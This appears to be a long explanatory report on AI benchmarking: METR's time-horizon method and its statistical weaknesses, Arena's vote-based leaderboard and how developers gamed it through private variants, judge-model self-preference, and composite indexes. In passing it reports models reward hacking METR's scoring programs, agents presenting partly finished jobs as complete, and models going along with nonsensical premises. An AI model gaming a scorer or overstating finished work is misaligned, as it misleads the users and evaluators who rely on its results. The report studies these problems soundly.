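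*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why METR uses time as its measure. Agents seemed able to do most single steps but struggled to string many together, so longer tasks should be harder for them. METR also found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

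METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. It has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

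Next, METR tries out harnesses on a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the model on every task, typically six to eight times. Staff then look for reward hacks and correct the affected scores. In a reward hack, a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. The process takes at least a week or two.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length. METR set out the formula in a research note in March 2026, and it simplifies to:

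p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting procedure chooses two numbers for each model, h and β, to match its successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, the result is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%:

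80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Some of the tasks are close variants of one another, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight.

GPT-5's results from August 2025 show how much the curve contains besides the headline number. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quoted METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the steepness:

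β = ln 4 / ln(137 / 25) ≈ 0.815

For an eight-hour task, or 480 minutes, the formula then gives:

p(480) = 1 / (1 + (480 / 137)^0.815) ≈ 0.26

The curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on about 66% of one-hour tasks and about 26% of eight-hour tasks. Predicted success falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the point where it reaches 50%. Someone who can tolerate only one failure in five has to use the 80% horizon, which is less than a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

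### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR reports that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

A model with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models, so a model that fails a task will often fail it again when rerun. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, whereas METR's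 curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

The horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job a model can do. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer, because its human testers start with little background knowledge. Someone who has worked on a project for years could do the equivalent work faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to eight hours of their work. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automated tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own research work imply far shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's chart do.

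METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, but it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some areas, task length is a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time humans needed for video-understanding tasks correlated only weakly with models' success, and a 2026 study that found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

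*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. It found the horizons useful for ranking models but warned that they depend on the choice of problems and people, and so are not fixed properties of a model. GPT-5's horizon of about two hours therefore applies to METR's software tasks, a qualification that headlines rarely include.

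### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time at about four months for models released since 2023. For this version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

The new tasks changed the estimates even though the models stayed the same. The table shows some of these estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, after the January release, and its interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

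| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| OpenAI o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
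| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h |

GPT-5's time horizon rose 55% and the first GPT-4's fell 35%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend line became steeper.

The "seven months" and "four months" doubling times cover different periods and are based on different tasks. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period from 2019 and 165 days for models since 2023. The new tasks reduced the second figure to 131 days. About half of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from starting the count later, and most of the other half probably comes from the change of tasks. METR thought the new tasks followed a slightly different pattern of difficulty, but considered them better overall.

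METR also switched to different testing software at the same time, but this affected the results far less than the choice of harness did on ARC-AGI-3. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes with the old software and 57 with the new, and o3's was 116 minutes with the old and 119 with the new.

Forecasters used the chart straight away. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach about 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12 hours literally because the test was nearly saturated and had too few very long tasks to tell strong models apart.

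### Running out of long tasks

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By spring 2026, it had few of these left for the best models. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The same problem had already affected the estimate for Opus 4.6. The upper end of its interval, 66 hours, is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

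In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, which confirmed that it needed harder tasks. METR thought the model was roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. Its staff learned more from the model's failures. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

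METR used a handful of tasks for its later tests of Claude models, including five for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In one of the five, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, the model takes part in a constrained version of a public competition for AI research and development. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests reasoning about conceptual arguments that people have rated.

In November, METR described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks where success is easy to check. It based this mainly on the model's strong result on the speedrun and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. METR drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR received no payment, but its conclusion about Mythos 5.2 depends more on the developer's cooperation than a time horizon does.

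### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026. The accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), focuses on abilities that could help automate AI research. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are much more open-ended.

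Growth has continued on the first kind. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks frontier models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is a plausible figure given the earlier estimates. If it means 40 hours, the longest horizon more than tripled in the seven months between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-6 Astra in September, doubling about every four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Forty hours would also be well above Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year and roughly at its 80th percentile.

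The 3.6-month doubling time, about 110 days, falls between two estimates that Time Horizon 1.1 had already given: 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. It is therefore not evidence of a further acceleration by itself. But small differences in the doubling time greatly change forecasts that extend the trend. The time horizon grows tenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven.

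The open-ended tasks gave less impressive results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relayed a report by MIT Technology Review on two of them:

- Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees did not consider a single one useful.
- Models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. This is probably the same argument test that METR gave to Opus 5.5.

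Models have still improved at designing tests. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR set the bar lower than usefulness. The summary of Faisal's article stated that no model had cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, so Faisal seems to have missed this distinction or used a different standard.

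The contrast between the two kinds of task probably comes from how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easy when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. METR's original tasks are all scored automatically, so the chart shows how models do on the kind of work where training is easiest.

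Open-ended tests have weaknesses too. A few METR employees decide what counts as useful, and their tastes could affect the result, though they design such tests for a living and are better placed to judge than almost anyone else. How bad the models' results are also depends on how often the same people would approve a human colleague's first draft. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised bold forecasts about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

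### How firm are the numbers?

Most of the detailed criticism concerns Time Horizon 1.1, and a good deal of it comes from METR itself. That version has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR had human timings for only five of them, and experts estimated the rest. Those 31 tasks largely determine the horizons of the best models, so the part of the chart that gets the most attention has the weakest human data.

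In its March 2026 note, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task listed as 20 hours long could easily be a ten-hour task. The longest tasks in the data are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, so the errors don't simply cancel out. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

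It also tried a cruder check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. The long horizons therefore don't depend entirely on a few tasks with greatly exaggerated lengths.

The choice of tasks matters even more. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling its own tasks and runs, and they often extend from half the estimate to double it. Opus 4.6 illustrates why. Excluding the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, lowers its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had failed one of them every time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

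METR thought the jump was genuine because Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems. The tasks are public, so contamination could also explain the jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. If the results are genuine, a few tasks that happen to suit a model can move its horizon by five hours.

The formula can also give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the curve slope more gently, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.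 The 80% horizon rose instead, almost doubling to more than two hours.

METR compared several other curves and found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. It had already found a mistaken software setting that made all the curves too shallow, and fixing it on 3 March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR says reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside the published intervals. That is fair, but the intervals are so wide that this isn't a demanding test. Most of the changes METR tried also lower the 50% figures for the best models, so the headline numbers were probably somewhat too high.

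Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. The chart has a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as going from 30 minutes to five hours. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for the models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, so that tenfold jump was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

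Replacing METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve improved predictions for held-out tasks on all 12 measures used. Time horizon estimates changed most for older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's intervals.

The researchers explicitly don't challenge the exponential growth, and one of their results supports METR's chart. They plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's. The chart may therefore accurately show growing ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

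Their warning about longer tasks is more relevant to the November update. A work-week horizon lies just past the end of the range they studied, and difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 40 and 100 hours are about equally hard for a model, a small improvement could make its horizon jump from one to the other.

METR treats how long each task takes a human as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from 29 November, carried the uncertainty in those lengths through to the final results, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, although they might have needed much longer to finish it. Taking them into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would offset some or all of the downward corrections in METR's own note.

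Each model's horizon also depends on how fast the people METR timed were. If they were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. METR's estimate of how fast horizons are growing on its tasks is therefore more reliable than the number of hours it gives for any one model.

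An error that grows with task length would still change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to test this. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones. The best models would then have longer horizons than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

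## How do rankings based on human preference work, and how have they been gamed?

Arena, a public leaderboard, compares models by letting users choose between two models' answers. This lets it cover common requests that no program can reliably score, such as help with a wedding speech or a plain explanation of a tenancy agreement. METR's time horizon, by contrast, covers work that a program can score. According to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders later renamed it LMArena, turned it into a company in 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026.

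### From votes to ratings

A user types any prompt and receives answers from two models, whose names Arena hides. The user then votes for one answer or declares a tie. Simply counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a rating R and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings:

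P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

People often call Arena's scores Elo ratings because both use the same formula. Arena's software calculates the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely.

For a lead of 20 points, the exponent is −0.05 and the formula gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 0.891), or about 53%. A lead of 100 points gives about 64%. Because only differences matter, ratings from separate leaderboards can't be compared.

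The top models in the text ranking appear very close. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家 listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1501. Ignoring ties, Carbon would beat Opus 4.7 in about 54% of comparisons. Carbon's rating had a margin of error of 10 points after 4,262 votes, so its 7-point lead over the second model, Gemini 4 Argon, could easily be luck.

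The Bradley-Terry model puts all the AI models on a single scale. If voters prefer A to B and B to C, it predicts that they will prefer A to C, even if A and C have never been compared directly. It also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, an assumption that critics challenged in 2025.

### What wins votes besides a correct answer

Checking facts is slow, and voters can see at once that an answer is long and well laid out. In 2024, LMArena controlled for length and markdown (the codes that produce headings, bold type and bullet points) and found that the ranking changed. This correction, called style control, adds a term to the formula:

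P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + s) / 400))

Style control removes the rating points that a model gains from the style of its answers. The software uses all the votes to estimate how much extra length and formatting usually help. Suppose model A wins 53% of its comparisons with model B, a lead of about 20 points, but its longer answers are worth 30 points. With style control, A would be about 10 points behind.

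Style control can overcorrect, because some answers are longer only because they contain more useful information. It also doesn't correct for qualities it doesn't measure, such as flattery or agreeableness. In March 2026, Arena published BullshitBench, which asks models questions based on nonsensical premises. The share of questions on which a model clearly objected ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models. A user who believes the premise may well prefer a model that accepts it, and counting words and headings won't correct for that preference.

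In July 2026, Arena began measuring accuracy directly. It randomly samples comparisons, extracts the factual claims from both answers, and has AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true. Models that voters liked were only slightly more accurate than others.

Users can now choose a ranking in which accuracy counts for 25%, although it isn't the default. As accuracy gets more weight, OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rise or stay level, while Anthropic's and Google's fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 falls sharply. Votes still count for most of this ranking, which is sensible because a model could avoid every false claim by saying nothing useful.

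### The Llama 4 case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025 and advertised its high Arena rating. But the rating came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters and that differed from the one people could download.

After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. The experimental version had ranked second. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and had not interpreted the rules as LMArena expected (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena promised to update the rules, which suggests that the old ones were unclear.

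### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's problems went well beyond one model. They analysed about two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this and said they began the study after a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

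"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing on Arena. Developers could test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and release only the one with the best score. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images.

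Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of several ratings is on average too high, even if the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

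Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the higher score.

Arena had a better argument about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though the summary of the same section says that 10 variants raised it by about 100. Arena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

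Arena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. Carbon's 10-point margin of error in November 2026 implies a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average, or 2.25 standard errors. The ranking is so crowded that 11 extra points would have moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth to fourth.

New votes remove only the part of a variant's lead that came from luck. If the variants really differ, a developer that tests 27 of them can keep the one voters like best, and its advantage will last. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the voters' favourite is also the most useful model, but the Llama 4 case shows that a developer can tune a variant to voters' tastes.

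### Who gets the votes and prompts

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena gave some developers much more data than others. Every comparison shows a developer what real users ask. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

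Arena also said the study undercounted open models, which by Arena's own statistics made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions. The study's figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding its open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

To test whether the extra data helps, the researchers trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. As that data's share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is the study's widely quoted relative gain of 112%. The training did little for other kinds of task. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the result did not show how people would vote.

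In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained image generators using five million of its own votes and explicit quality criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live human-vote ranking. The result is some evidence that developers with more Arena data can use it to climb the rankings, although image generators are not chatbots and the criteria may have contributed to the gain.

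### What changed in the rules

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as of autumn 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena sends private results only to the developer, which may also withdraw an unreleased model during testing |
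| Set a public limit on private variants | Several variants allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Choose models for comparisons fairly | Usually equal chances, with adjustments; the rating calculation corrects for unequal sampling |
| List every retired model | Public list |

The changes address the Llama 4 problem better than they address private testing. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's general release must now confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test to avoid a bad score.

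Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release. This addresses the problem that the best-scoring of many variants may have scored well partly by luck. Developers can still use private tests to learn what voters like, and Arena still shares conversation data with them when it tests their unreleased models.

Arena also changed its rules on system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, during 2026. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose the system prompt for a public model in testing, but the later version omits that permission. Outsiders can also check more of the process than in 2025, because Arena has released its ranking software and some of its data.

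### Arena in late 2026

Arena is now a substantial business. LMArena's *New Product* announced paid evaluations for companies and AI developers in September 2025. By June 2026, Arena reported annualised revenue of $100 million, more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* put its valuation at $1.7 billion. Arena therefore has the same conflict of interest as other evaluators that sell services to AI developers, and it has more to lose if a large customer leaves.

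Its rankings have also spread beyond chat. In web development, users compare working pages built by two models. The agent ranking, launched in June 2026, uses no paired votes. Arena gives each user a randomly chosen model and records what happens during the work. Arena began with five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
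- whether the agent successfully carries out corrections
- how quickly it recovers from errors in the terminal
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

For each signal, Arena compares the model's average result with the average for a randomly chosen model. The headline score, called net improvement, is the average of these differences. Because Arena assigns models at random, a model can't look better merely because users choose it for easier work. Users can still miss faults. Arena found agents that presented partly finished jobs as complete, which a user might well mark as a success.

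These were the leaders in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1520 | Gemini 4 Neon, 1513 |
| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2, 1824 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1819 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1772 |
| Agents | Claude Fable 5.2, 27.4% | Claude Opus 5.5, 19.1% | Gemini 4 Neon, 18.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked fifth in web development and seventh among agents, and no OpenAI model was in the text top ten. The top text model had changed since early September, when IT之家 reported Claude Fable 5 in first place with 1507 points.

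The text ranking is now a poor measure of a model's ability to do difficult work. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is nine months older, both had 1503 points, but they scored 79% and 0.5% respectively on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. Most everyday questions probably don't need the newer model's extra ability, so voters choose between two good answers largely on taste. Fable 5.2 has a clear lead in the agent ranking, probably because agent tasks give a model more chances to fail.

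Developers seem to rely on Arena less than they did in 2025. Neither Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 nor Google's for Carbon includes an Arena rating, though Google may have had no public rating to report, since Carbon didn't enter the text ranking until about two weeks after its announcement. A summary of the Gemini 4 Neon launch mentions a result from the agent ranking, not the text ranking.

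### When another model picks the winner

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a model trained to predict human preferences to give new models a provisional rating. Arena says this takes hours, rather than the days needed to collect human votes. Other evaluators use models instead of human voters. Artificial Analysis has models compare the analysis and presentation of the office projects in AA-Briefcase, and does the same for its version of GDPval, another test of professional work.

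Models used as judges share some of the human bias toward style. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reported on an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases when the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% of cases when they changed the length. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent.

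Model judges also tend to recognise and favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that the better models were trained to recognise their own answers, the more they preferred them. In September 2026, Arena reported that model judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. At that rate, a model whose answers people picked in 40% of comparisons would pick its own in about 68%.

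Part of this self-preference may be justified, since a strong model often writes the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that much self-preference matched real differences in quality, but that some harmful self-preference remained when the judge's own answer was wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offered a more innocent explanation for some of those cases. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise wrong answers to it from any model.

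The bias can extend to other models from the judge's developer. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical method to separate bias from real differences in quality. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. Google's guidance for businesses also warns that judges may give related models higher scores, as Lagonsin (2026) described in October in *Google warns LLM judges are biased &amp; unreliable*.

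The mixed panels at Artificial Analysis remove only part of this bias. For AA-Briefcase, the pairwise judges are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of them, chosen at random, decides each comparison alone, and the software balances how many comparisons each judge decides. A biased judge can therefore still decide a comparison wrongly, but it has less influence on the final rating than it would as the only judge.

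A made-up example shows how much this helps. Suppose each judge, choosing between two equally good answers, picks its own developer's answer 65% of the time and has no preference when neither answer is its developer's. If Claude were the only judge, Anthropic's models would lead equally good rivals by about 108 points. On the panel, Claude's bias and GPT's cancel out when an Anthropic model meets an OpenAI model. But when an Anthropic model meets one from Moonshot, which has no judge on the panel, only Claude is biased. Anthropic's model would then win 55% of the time, which gives it a lead of about 35 points over an equally good rival.

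Panels drawn from the three biggest American developers are thus fairest to those developers. Adding a Chinese model as a judge would help Moonshot or Alibaba, depending on which model Artificial Analysis chose, but every panel will leave some developers out. Gemini 4 Argon is the only judge for Code2Video-AA, in which models write code that produces a video, so a narrow Google lead on that test would deserve particular suspicion.

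## How are many benchmarks combined into one number?

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 led its agent ranking and Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anyone who wants to name a single best model has to combine results like these, as composite indexes do.

Two prominent indexes combine benchmarks in nearly opposite ways. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same nine tests and averages the results using weights it chose. Epoch AI collects whatever results exist for a model across dozens of tests and estimates the ability level that best explains them.

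### A weighted average of nine tests

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has four categories, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Complete 91 tasks from four simulated office projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out 657 workflows in business apps such as Gmail and Salesforce |
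| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Complete 100 tasks based on long professional documents |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make 132 changes to open-source projects |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete 66 tasks in a terminal |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Complete 70 scientific tasks in a terminal |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve 40 research-level physics problems |
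| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer 3,000 factual questions, and avoid guessing |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 expert-level questions |

Most of these tests produce a percentage. A model that scores 50% on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 0.15, gets 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 index points for it. The index is the sum of the points from all the tests.

AA-Briefcase is harder to include because it produces an Elo-style rating, which has no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis converts the rating R into a share of the available points:

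share = (R − 500) / 2000

Artificial Analysis treats any share below 0 as 0 and any share above 1 as 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1000, so its share is 0.25, which gives it 3.75 of the 15 available points. A model rated 1100 has a share of 0.30 and gets 4.5 points. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 index points, the same as a lead of five percentage points on FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis chose this scaling, and if it had divided by 1000 instead of 2000, the same lead in office work would count for twice as much.

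AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for declining questions the model can't answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on 59% of those questions, so it gets 41% of the five points, or about two. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would get all five points but none of the ten for accuracy.

Artificial Analysis chose the weights. It said an earlier revision was meant to bring the index closer to real-world problem solving, add private tests to prevent gaming, and reduce saturation. Those aims help explain why long agent tasks count for so much, but they don't determine exact weights, such as 15% for one test and 5% for another. The weights have also changed since June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the largest, 20%, to a test that is no longer in the index.

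A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how far apart the models score on it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the top three models were about three percentage points apart in late November, which is worth only 0.3 index points. Cognition measured a gap of about 28 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 2.0. A gap of that size is worth 4.2 index points, more than the difference between first and third place on the index. A new, difficult test can therefore decide a ranking even if its official weight is modest.

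### Estimating ability from incomplete results

A weighted average only works if every model has been run on every test. Each time Artificial Analysis changes the tests, it has to run the models again, and many older ones are rerun later or dropped. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of the gallery's models. Only 15 of them had a score on version 5.0 on 2 November.

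The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem with item response theory, a statistical method from education. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams, some harder than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. σ is the S-shaped function on the right.

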